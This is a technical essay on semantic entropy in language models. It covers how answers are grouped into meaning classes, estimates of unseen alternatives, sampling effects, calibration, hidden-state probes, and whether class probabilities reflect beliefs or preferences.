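Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives 1998 and two give 1 October 1998. Their method put the year and the full date in different classes, so semantic entropy, unlike string entropy, flagged a likely confabulation even though the answers were consistent. They comment that the split would be right in some contexts, but that the difference probably doesn't matter in this one.

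Suppose a model gives ten answers to such a question: four of "1998", four of "1 October 1998" and two of "1999". The menu depends on the level of detail:

| Classes | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By mutual entailment | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.05 | "1998" and "1 October 1998" tie |
| By year | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 1998 |

The model has no single favourite on the first menu. On the second, it favours 1998 over 1999 by four to one.

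The difference of 0.55 follows from a general rule. If a class f of the finer partition lies inside a class c of the coarser one, the probability of f is P(c) × P(f | c). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

H(fine) = −Σ P(f) [log P(c) + log P(f | c)]

where the sum runs over the fine classes. The probabilities of the fine classes inside c add up to P(c), so the first term gives the entropy of the coarse partition. The second term gives the average entropy inside the coarse classes:

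H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ P(c) H(fine classes inside c)

In the example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" are equally common inside the 1998 class, so its entropy is log 2, or 0.69. The 1999 class isn't divided, so its entropy is zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.55. The relation between string entropy and semantic entropy is the special case where every fine class is a single string.

Dividing each class into k parts raises the entropy by at most log k. Grouping dates by day instead of by year could add up to log 365, or 5.9 nats, although the entropy measured from ten answers can't exceed 2.3 nats. This makes entropies hard to compare across questions. A launch date leaves more room for detail than a capital city, so a model that is equally consistent about the main point of both may get a higher entropy for the launch date.

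A coarser partition doesn't always work. Suppose an eleventh answer is "in the late 1990s". It doesn't belong to a single class in a partition by year, because it fits both 1998 and 1999. Sorting by decade would put all eleven answers in one class and hide the disagreement about the year. The researcher could also give the vague answer its own class, but it doesn't contradict either of the other two.

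### Alternatives that can both be true

Options on a menu are supposed to exclude each other, but "1998" and "1 October 1998" can both be true, even though mutual entailment puts them in different classes. The class probabilities are therefore easy to misread. The class "1998" has a probability of 0.4, but eight of the ten answers imply that the launch was in 1998. One could instead score each statement by the share of answers that imply it, which gives 0.8 for "1998", 0.4 for "1 October 1998" and 0.2 for "1999". These scores add up to 1.4, so they can't be the probabilities of exclusive options.

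The even odds between "1998" and "1 October 1998" also don't show any conflict about the launch date, since only the amount of detail varies. A model that always gives 1 October when asked for the day may still give only the year half the time when asked a less specific question.

A defender of semantic classes can treat the alternatives as acts of answering, which are mutually exclusive. A model that answers "in 1998" has not answered "on 1 October 1998", even if both answers would be true. This satisfies probability theory and Luce's formula, which require only that one outcome occurs at a time. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are also separate acts, so this defence removes the reason for grouping them, which is that they make the same claim. A theory that groups answers by their claims has to deal with claims that entail other claims, as "on 1 October 1998" entails "in 1998".

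A better solution is to divide the choice into stages, as in a nested logit model. The first stage is the year, with probabilities of 0.8 for 1998 and 0.2 for 1999. If the year is 1998, the answer includes the day with probability 0.5. By the refinement rule, the total entropy of 1.05 is 0.50 for the year plus 0.55 for the amount of detail. This separates disagreement about the facts from variation in detail. If some answers gave 3 March 1998, a further stage could distinguish the days. But the researcher has to choose the stages, and "in the late 1990s" still doesn't fit the first stage.

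### When more detail makes a better answer

Users may see a more detailed answer as an improvement on a vaguer one, so whether one answer can replace another may depend on the direction of the replacement. Bulian and colleagues build this into their definition. An answer can replace a reference answer if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

- It contains all the relevant information in the reference answer.
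- It doesn't add misleading information or too much superfluous information.

One question asks which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans. Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS". The shorter answer can't replace the longer one, because it leaves out a relevant cause. Similarly, "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" as a description of the weather in Southern California.

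People applied this standard fairly consistently, with two ratings of the same pair agreeing 92% of the time. But the relation isn't symmetric, so it doesn't yield equivalence classes. Forcing it to be symmetric makes it fit people's judgements less well. A symmetric version of Bulian and colleagues' classifier matched 84.6% of the ratings, compared with 89.7% for the original.

Ranking answers from vague to specific would describe such judgements better than sorting the answers into classes. "1 October 1998" would rank above "1998", and "1999" would be on a separate branch. But someone would still have to choose a level of detail to get a menu from the ranking.

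Accepting extra detail is also risky, because a language model may have invented it. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that their classifier generally accepted answers with added details, such as a middle name or a more precise date.

### A menu for each claim

Long answers make a single menu impractical. Suppose a biography states ten independent facts, and for each one the model gives its usual version 90% of the time and the same alternative version 10% of the time. Two biographies agree on any one fact with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14. The entropy over whole biographies is 3.25 nats, ten times the entropy for one fact. Sorting whole biographies by meaning would therefore make the model look very uncertain, even though it is fairly consistent on each fact.

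Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by building a separate menu for each of many questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage. The procedure then has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the factual claims in each biography. The 21 biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
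3. GPT-4 gives three new answers to each question, with the preceding text of the biography in its prompt.
4. DeBERTa groups the new answers and the original claim, using the looser rule that tolerates differences in detail.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

If the four answers to a question agree, the entropy is zero. If one of them differs from the other three, it is 0.56, and if all four differ from each other, it is 1.39. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the uncertainty is treated as maximal.

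The scores predicted false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether a claim was true, one of which first showed it the new answers. The exception was that, when the methods could reject the most doubtful 20% of claims, the one that showed GPT-4 the new answers had slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

Farquhar and colleagues used fixed questions instead of just having GPT-4 rewrite each sentence, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their profession. Removing this variation makes sense when the aim is to find errors, but deciding what to mention is part of writing a biography. If a model mentions a prize in half of its biographies, a menu of answers to "Which prize did she win?" leaves out the choice of whether to mention the prize.

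The model that writes the questions also affects the level of detail. "When was she born?" and "In which decade was she born?" produce different menus for the same claim. Farquhar and colleagues ask for varied questions with answers as short as a name, a place or a thing. They report that badly targeted questions are the procedure's main source of error.

The frequencies are also hard to interpret as choice probabilities. Each menu contains only four answers, including the original claim, which comes from a different prompt. The new answers depend on the preceding text, so a mistake early in a biography can affect later menus. The procedure asks six questions about each of 150 claims, which produces 900 small menus. These menus don't determine the probability of a whole biography, because the claims can depend on one another. For example, a model that changes a person's birthplace may also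 change their nationality.

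## How many alternatives a finite sample misses

Ten answers fall into at most ten classes, and usually fewer. A menu based on them lists only the meanings that turned up, while the model assigns some probability to many others. If a class has probability p, ten independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^10, which is 35% when p is 0.1 and 90% when p is 0.01.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the expected number of classes missing from n answers as K(1 − 1/K)^n, where K is the number of equally likely classes. For example, if a user asks a model to name a continent and each of the seven is equally likely, ten answers would miss about 1.5 continents on average.

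### Unseen species

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. The naturalist Steven Corbet collected butterflies in the Malay Peninsula and published his counts in 1941. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times (reprinted in Ma and Yang, 2025, *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*). In 1943, Corbet, the statistician Ronald Fisher and C. B. Williams used such counts to estimate how many species collectors had missed. A catch with many species seen only once suggests that many others remain uncaught.

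The standard estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen classes, is f1/n, where n is the number of answers and f1 is the number of classes seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it grew out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If one answer is set aside, its class is new to the rest of the sample only if no other answer belongs to it. Doing this for each answer in turn therefore gives a new class f1 times out of n. The remaining share, 1 − f1/n, is the estimated coverage of the sample.

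This argument applies to a sample of n − 1 answers, so the estimate is slightly biased for n answers. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, put this bias at no more than 1/n, or 0.1 for ten answers. Chance variation is a bigger problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the estimate is within 0.16 of the truth for 1,000 answers and within 0.52 for 100. For ten answers the guaranteed margin is 1.70, which is useless because the quantity must lie between 0 and 1.

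### From coverage to a number of classes

McCabe and colleagues convert the coverage into an estimate of the number of classes. If the sample contains k classes, the estimate is k divided by the coverage:

|S| = kn / (n − f1)

Suppose ten answers form four classes with five, three, one and one members. Two classes occur only once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10 = 0.2 and the estimated coverage is 0.8. The estimated number of classes is then 4/0.8 = 5, one more than the sample contains.

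It does so by assuming that unseen classes are as probable, on average, as the seen ones. The four seen classes have a total probability of 0.8, or 0.2 each on average, so the missing 0.2 is enough for one more class, making five. But unseen classes tend to be rarer, which is partly why they are unseen. The same ten answers are also consistent with twenty unseen classes of probability 0.01 each, which would bring the menu to 24 alternatives.

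The formula also breaks down at the extremes. If no class occurs exactly once, it returns k and adds nothing. If every answer is in its own class, it divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses an entailment judge's probabilities for each pair of answers. They link every pair with a strength equal to the average probability of entailment in the two directions, and compute

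U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links, the normalized Laplacian. If the answers form groups that match perfectly inside and not at all outside, U is the number of groups. Partial matches give values in between. The hybrid estimate is the larger of U and the Good–Turing figure, or U alone when every answer is in its own class.

The hybrid is weakest in that last case. No term in U can exceed 1, so the estimate for ten answers with ten different meanings is at most ten, even though such a sample is the clearest sign that many more meanings exist.

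*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that paraphrases the judge fails to merge inflate f1. If one of the two single answers in the example paraphrases the answers in a larger class, the sample has three classes, one of them a singleton, and the estimate drops from 5 to 3.3.

### Why the entropy is too low

Missing classes also lower the measured entropy. Suppose two meanings are equally likely, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats, and a researcher draws two answers. Half the time the answers agree and the measured entropy is 0; otherwise it is 0.69, so the average is 0.35. The measured value is too low on average for any distribution with more than one outcome, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading term of the shortfall as (r − 1)/(2n) nats for r classes and a large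 sample of n answers. With five classes and ten answers, this is 0.2 nats. With hundreds of classes, ten answers are far too few for the approximation to apply.

To correct the entropy, McCabe and colleagues adapt a formula that Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen devised for ecology:

H = −Σ q_i log q_i / (1 − (1 − q_i)^n)

Each q_i is the share of answers in class i multiplied by k/|S|. In the example, the shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.4, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. The denominator is the chance that a class with probability q_i appears in the sample. This chance is 0.57 for each of the two smallest classes, so each counts as itself plus about 0.8 of a similar class that the sample missed. The entropy rises from 1.17 to 1.45.

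McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true entropy, so they used semantic entropy from 100 answers as the reference. The table gives the range across models of the mean squared error with ten answers:

| Questions | Right answers per question | Plain estimate | Good–Turing coverage | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
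| SQuAD 2.0 | 1 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1–15 | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |
| POTATO | 2–722 | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |

The hybrid was best for every model and every set of questions. On BioASQ it cut the typical error (the square root of these figures) from 1.3–1.4 nats to 0.8–0.9, which is still more than the entropy of an even choice between two meanings.

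McCabe and colleagues also used the POTATO questions to compare entailment judges. The POTATO question with the most right answers, 722, asks for a piece by Beethoven. Yet the errors were mostly larger on BioASQ than on POTATO. The number of right answers is a poor guide to how many different answers a model might give, since a model that can name hundreds of Beethoven's works may still name the same few. For GPT-4o-mini's answers to POTATO, McCabe and colleagues found little correlation between the number of acceptable classes and the number that appeared in 100 answers.

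The correction can also overestimate entropy. For three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers. One was very rare, but both appeared among the first ten answers, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. The reference can also miss classes, since a class with probability 0.001 is absent from 100 answers about 90% of the time.

### How far better formulas help

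In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested estimates of the number of classes directly, again with 100 answers as the reference. With ten answers, a plain count was wrong by 3.65 classes on average. The Good–Turing formula was wrong by 3.30, the hybrid by 3.06, and their own method, which blends coverage with a different measure of similarity, by 3.01. Raising the sample to fifty answers cut the plain count's error to 1.54, a much larger improvement than any formula gave at ten, although those fifty answers were half of the reference sample.

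More accurate counts did not always predict errors better. With ten answers, plain entropy had an average AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.694 for Pan and colleagues' score.

McCabe and Huang cite a theorem that no formula can reliably estimate the number of classes, K, from fewer than about K/log K answers. By this rule, ten answers are enough for at most 35 classes, and 722 classes would require at least about 110. These figures are rough because the theorem concerns large samples.

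Ma and Yang's method, published in November 2025, ignores which class is which and works from the list of counts alone, such as 5, 3, 1 and 1. It treats each class as having a hidden probability r, drawn from an unknown distribution π. The count for such a class is roughly a Poisson variable with mean nr, so the probability that a class occurs j times is

f(j) = ∫ e^(−nr) (nr)^j / j! dπ(r)

The method finds the π that makes the observed counts most likely and computes the entropy from it. The method is called nonparametric because π can have any shape. When the number of classes is unknown, Ma and Yang add classes with a count of zero until adding more no longer improves a penalized measure of fit.

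Fitted to the words in 60 of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the method predicted the number of new words in the others more closely than competing methods did. The gains were small with language models. Ma and Yang tested four models on three sets of questions, and their entropy estimate had a higher AUROC than the plain one in 9 of the 12 combinations, but never by more than 0.015. They attribute the modest gains to the small number of answers.

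They also note that no sample can distinguish an endless list of very rare classes from a finite list that merges those classes into one. The estimates are therefore of an effective number of alternatives, which includes only those common enough to detectably affect a sample of that size.

The ranking of models can depend on whether one counts only the distinct answers observed or estimates a total that includes unseen ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment that asked each model 1,000 times for a possible use of language models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most distinct uses, but a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had the highest estimated total.

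### Settings that remove alternatives

Some alternatives are missing because the researcher's settings rule them out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for a French city, and the model answers in one token: "Paris" with probability 0.70, "Lyon" 0.15, "Nice" 0.08 and "Lille" 0.07. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps the first three, which total 0.93, and removes "Lille". Temperature leaves every answer possible but changes which ones are likely to turn up:

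| Settings | Probability of "Lille" | Chance that it appears in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.009 | 9% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

At temperature 0.5, "Paris" has a probability of 0.94, so applying nucleus sampling afterwards with a threshold of 0.9 would leave it as the only option. Good–Turing and its successors can't recover the options this removes, because they estimate only the unseen part of the truncated distribution from which the answers were sampled.

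Nucleus sampling at 0.9 can discard up to a tenth of the probability at each token, so the losses compound in longer answers. After twenty tokens, the strings that remain possible may hold as little as 0.9^20, or 12%, of the original probability. A meaning remains possible if any of its wordings does, so truncation is less likely to remove a meaning than a particular string.

The two original papers used different sampling settings. Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures gave more varied but less accurate answers, and at 1.5 many were nonsense that their entailment judge classified correctly only 61% of the time. They left top-k and nucleus sampling to later work. They also tried a form of beam search, which concentrates on the most probable strings. It cut their measure of diversity from 0.49 to 0.26 but lowered AUROC only from 0.758 to 0.735.

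Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with both a top-k cut of 50 and a nucleus cut of 0.9. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and marked it right or wrong. They report that their method isn't particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. This is reassuring for error prediction, but whether "Lille" is an alternative still depends on the settings. McCabe and colleagues used neither cut, so their counts of unseen classes don't apply directly to the 2024 results.

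### Whether a very rare answer is on the menu

If every class with positive probability counted as an alternative, we would learn almost nothing about the model from the size of a menu. Softmax gives every token some probability, so without truncation every string within the length limit is available after every prompt. The menu of French cities would include Berlin and "a teapot", and its size would depend mainly on the vocabulary and the length limit. Still, this definition needs no arbitrary cut-off, and it fits Luce's rule, which gives each alternative a positive weight.

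The other answer is to set a threshold, for instance a probability of 0.01. At most 100 classes can reach it, so the menu is finite, but finding it still takes many answers. For a 95% chance of seeing a given class with probability 0.01, a researcher needs 299 answers, and a class with probability 0.1 takes 29. The menu also depends on how finely answers are divided into classes. With a threshold of 0.05, "Lille" is an alternative because its probability is 0.07, but if half of those answers add the region and form a separate class, each class has a probability of 0.035 and neither is on the menu.

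Whether the menu includes every class with positive probability or only those above a threshold matters for revealed preference, the economists' practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. A commuter who takes the train reveals a preference for it over the car only if the car was available. If every class with positive probability is on the menu, a very rare answer was available and the model hardly ever gave it, which is strong evidence of a low weight. Under a threshold, the same answer was never an option, so its rarity isn't evidence about the model's preferences. Because a threshold excludes answers for being rare, it discards the clearest evidence of what a model avoids. Positive probability is therefore the better rule for inferring preferences, even though nobody can write out the menu it defines.

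Under either rule, a class's absence from the sample doesn't show that it is a rejected alternative. A sample of ten answers has about a 5% chance of missing a class with probability 0.26, so a fairly probable alternative can go unseen. With a hundred answers, a class with probability 0.03 has about the same chance of being missed. If the researcher's sampler settings exclude a class, drawing more answers under those settings will never reveal it.

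When the model's weights are public, a researcher who suspects that the sample missed an alternative can compute the probabilities of a few wordings of it and add them up. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of the class, since other wordings can only add to it. But the researcher has to think of the missing alternative first, which sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

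## Whether the meaning classes belong to the model or to the observer

A model that tracks meanings as it writes could produce the same answers, with the same class frequencies, as a model that only predicts tokens and whose answers a judge sorts into classes. Researchers can't tell from the output alone whether the classes reflect something in the model, so they have looked at how training changes class probabilities and at the model's internal states.

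### Calibration for a collapsing function

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument that the classes belong partly to the model. It starts with a collapsing function B, any rule that maps a question and an answer string to a class. As with semantic classes, the probability of a class is the total probability of its strings, but B need not group strings by meaning.

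The model's confidence is the probability of its most probable class. A model is calibrated for B if its confidence matches its accuracy. Among questions where the confidence is 0.7, for example, the most probable class should be right 70% of the time.

Next-token training penalizes a model only for giving low probability to the text that occurs, without reference to meaning classes. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges anyway because a miscalibrated model would be easy to improve.

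Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling lowers the confidence to 0.6. The average loss then falls by

0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023 nats per question

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated for B exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such correction that is easy to learn.

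The model writes one token at a time, so whether a correction is easy depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. Let g be the probability that the answer will end up in the top class after a given next token. In the example, the correction multiplies that token's probability by 1 − 0.36g before rescaling. If Paris is the top class, "Paris" has g = 1 and a factor of 0.64. "The" might have g = 0.7 and a factor of about 0.75, and "Rome" has g = 0 and a factor of 1.

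The model therefore needs an estimate of g throughout the answer, even before the first token. This leads to the theory's main prediction, that a base model, which has had only next-token training, should be calibrated for B if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution over B's classes from the question alone. It doesn't have to be able to identify the right answer.

### The calibration errors

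Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, or in a sentence. In a third format, used only for mathematics, they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers used simple text rules to extract the final answer from most of the mathematics responses, and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to extract and group the factual answers.

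The calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On OpenMathInstruct, four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models had these errors:

| Model | Base: phrase | Base: sentence | Base: reasoning | Tuned: phrase | Tuned: sentence | Tuned: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
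| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four sets of questions, and their calibration error didn't depend on their accuracy. Most instruction-tuned models were overconfident. An error of 0.94 means a model is almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong, although the answer format may explain part of that error. Qwen models often reasoned at length even when told to be brief, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those responses.

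Calibration depends on the kind of tuning. A version of Mistral 7B trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated. The theory predicts this because imitation uses the same loss as pretraining. Further training on preferences between answers made the model's calibration much worse.

Reasoning made base models underconfident on GSM8K. Their most common answer was nearly always right but had only a small lead over the others. This also fits the theory, since a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer from the question.

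To test the condition directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of final answers on GSM8K without any reasoning. Where an add-on predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Calibration errors were large when the models reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and the add-ons also predicted poorly in these cases.

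The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 there, because models often repeat the misconceptions with confidence. Long texts are another exception. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that the entropy of whole generated texts didn't match the models' loss on human writing, and that the mismatch shrank very slowly with model size on two of the three data sets. At the estimated rate, a model ten times larger would have a mismatch only about 11% smaller.

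### Calibration for many partitions

These results are good evidence that class probabilities carry information about the world, even though a judge defines the classes afterwards. But the results don't single out one set of classes, because a model can be calibrated for several partitions at once.

In the extreme case, a function puts every answer in one class. The model's confidence is then always 1 and the right answer is always in that class, so calibration is perfect but uninformative.

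More useful partitions can also give equally good calibration. Suppose a model gives "1 October 1998" a probability of 0.5, "3 March 1998" 0.3 and "5 May 1999" 0.2 on many similar questions, and the first date is right 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. Grouping the answers by day gives a confidence of 0.5 and an accuracy of 50%, while grouping them by year gives 0.8 and 80%. The model is calibrated both times, so we can't use calibration to determine whether its alternatives are days or years.

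If all the class probabilities are calibrated, they stay calibrated under any fixed rule for merging classes, because the probabilities and the frequencies both add when classes are merged. Nakkiran and colleagues study only the most probable class, and they consider calibration of every class too strong to expect in general. But their theory restricts B only by requiring that the model can learn to predict its classes. This rules out some partitions, such as one by the final answers to hard problems, but it might allow a partition by the answer's first letter.

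Developers can also train a model to be calibrated for classes they have chosen. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement among its sampled answers tracks correctness. The judge of agreement can be an exact-match test, a measure of shared words or a language model. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* leaves the partition to the application and fixes it before evaluation, much as the purpose view recommends.

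### Reading semantic entropy from hidden states

Researchers can also look for the classes inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token and layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a hidden state.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether a question had high or low semantic entropy. They computed the labels from ten sampled answers to each question. The probes had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. The probes did only slightly worse when given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

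One test makes it less likely that the probes relied on superficial cues. Llama 2 7B answered 26% of a set of trivia questions correctly on its own and 78% with a helpful passage in the prompt. The passages cut average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. A probe trained only on questions without passages also gave much lower estimates when passages were present. But Kossen and colleagues suspect that a probe could do well on biomedical questions just by recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

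A model's semantic entropy depends on which judge groups its answers, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* goes too far in calling it "an inherent property of the model". The paper's probe also predicts only whether the entropy is high or low, which doesn't identify how the answers divide into meaning classes.

Later work has extended the method to other classes and targets:

- *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) trains probes on computer programs grouped by what they do.
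- *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains them on a model that searches the web, and warns that they may pick up conflicts or gaps in the search results as well as doubt about the answer.
- *Beyond Tokens* (2026) predicts the probability of the particular meaning that a string expresses. This is closer to a choice probability than entropy is, but it still presupposes a grouping.

Researchers may be able to identify meaning classes without a judge. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) describes a program that forecasts the distribution of a model's hidden state, averaged over the answer it is about to give. A researcher could look for natural groups in that distribution, although the groups found might depend on the layer and the clustering method. Such groups may also change during training. In experiments with three artificial languages, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found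 that next-token training first arranged hidden states by shared features of meaning, then, with enough capacity and time, only by the next token.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state. The model may still not use it.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose the random variation in two numbers in the hidden state has a correlation of 0.8, and only the first number differs between high-entropy and low-entropy questions. The best linear probe gives the first a weight of 1 and the second −0.8, because subtracting the second cancels some of the noise. Pushing the model along the probe's direction would therefore also change the second number, even though it doesn't differ between the two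 kinds of question.

Experiments that alter hidden states have had mixed results. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, could read the entropy of the next token from the states of Llama 3.1 70B, but pushing the states towards higher or lower entropy barely changed the output. Changing the model's representation of how surprising the last token was did have an effect. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, found directions associated with words for doubt and certainty, and pushing the states along them made models hesitate even on simple questions. Models therefore use some representations of uncertainty, but neither experiment involved classes of answers.

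*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped in a different hidden state just before a model mentioned a candidate answer in its reasoning. The swap often changed which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. A probe that reads a candidate from such a state may therefore be detecting the next word rather than the model's decision.

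The best evidence for classes in the model comes from another experiment by G. and Lindsey. They gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. On all eight prompts, the instruction-tuned version concentrated on far fewer topics than the base version. When they forced the instruction-tuned version to begin with a different topic, the rest of its answer became less predictable.

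They then asked the tuned model to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After it had freely chosen a food, they replaced its stored states for the prompt with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". In all eight subject areas, at least one version of this replacement made the model wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. When someone else really had written an opening about haggis, the same replacement made the model stop reporting this.

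A topic such as haggis covers a huge number of strings, so something like a class of answers affects the model's behaviour. But the replacement states came from a prompt that names haggis, so the model may only have detected a mismatch between its answer and the request. The topics are also broad, and nothing here shows whether the model would distinguish "a physicist" from "a nuclear physicist".

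The evidence on calibration and on topics also comes from different models. Base models are well calibrated but spread their answers over many topics, while tuned models settle on a topic but tend to be less well calibrated.

### Training on sets of synonyms

A more direct way to give a model classes is to train it on them. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* did this for nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each noun, verb or adjective in a text, the procedure takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens and keeps those that could replace the original word. One version keeps tokens whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.75 to the original's, and another uses the tuned version of the same model to pick the replacements.

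The new loss is −log Σ p(t), where the sum runs over the original word and its synonyms. If the original word is "placed", with a probability of 0.20, and its synonyms are "attached" (0.15) and "put" (0.10), the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the new loss is 0.80. Moving probability from "attached" to "placed" lowers the ordinary loss but doesn't change the new one.

The embeddings of models trained with sets of synonyms matched human similarity judgements more closely than those of models trained on the same text in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose on multiple-choice science questions but not on tests of common sense. Replacing the synonyms with random sets of words did not give the same gains, so grouping words by meaning seems to matter.

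The sets come partly from the model, which supplies the candidates and the embeddings. But a researcher chose the 0.75 threshold. Similarity above a threshold also isn't transitive, so the sets need not form a partition. If training like this became standard, semantic classes would describe models better, because developers would have built them in.

### Belief and preference

Even if the classes belonged to the model, their probabilities might not be preferences. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 80% doesn't necessarily want rain. Similarly, a base model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, and is right on 70% of such questions, has something like a degree of belief. Treating the logarithm of 0.7/0.3 as a difference in utility confuses expecting an answer with favouring it.

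Good calibration on factual questions is evidence against a preference for particular answers. If a model favoured some answers whether or not they were true, it would give them more often than they were right, and its confidence would exceed its accuracy.

Overconfidence doesn't prove a preference for an answer either. Suppose a model's information supports Paris with probability 0.6 and Lyon with 0.4. If training rewards only correct answers, the model's best policy is to answer "Paris" every time. The Paris class then has probability 1 instead of 0.6, which reflects at most a preference for being right, not for Paris.

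Buchanan and Foster similarly distinguish reasoning well from choosing consistently, so they tested models on risk, where no answer is correct. Evidence for a preference has to come from tasks like that. The odds between two classes should also stay roughly the same when a researcher rewords the question, changes the judge, or adds or removes options.

### Choices with no right answer

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested choices between numbers, baby names and invented city names. For each kind, a model compared 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, making 20,000 comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the option with each feature across five models, where chance is 0.50.

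| Feature | Share won |
|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70–0.79 |
| Name more popular among babies in 2020 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Name more popular among babies in 1960 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Name starting with a vowel | 0.60–0.76 |
| Name listed first | 0.51–0.82 |

These tendencies can't be beliefs about a correct answer, and they are quite similar across models from different companies. But Blumer and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could strengthen or remove some of them, often for no obvious reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, being listed first had a larger effect than any feature of the name in the table.

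Other work finds similar limits:

- *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a political questionnaire with 62 items. Answers to the two versions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.97, but a large difference between two languages in GPT-3.5's economic views disappeared.
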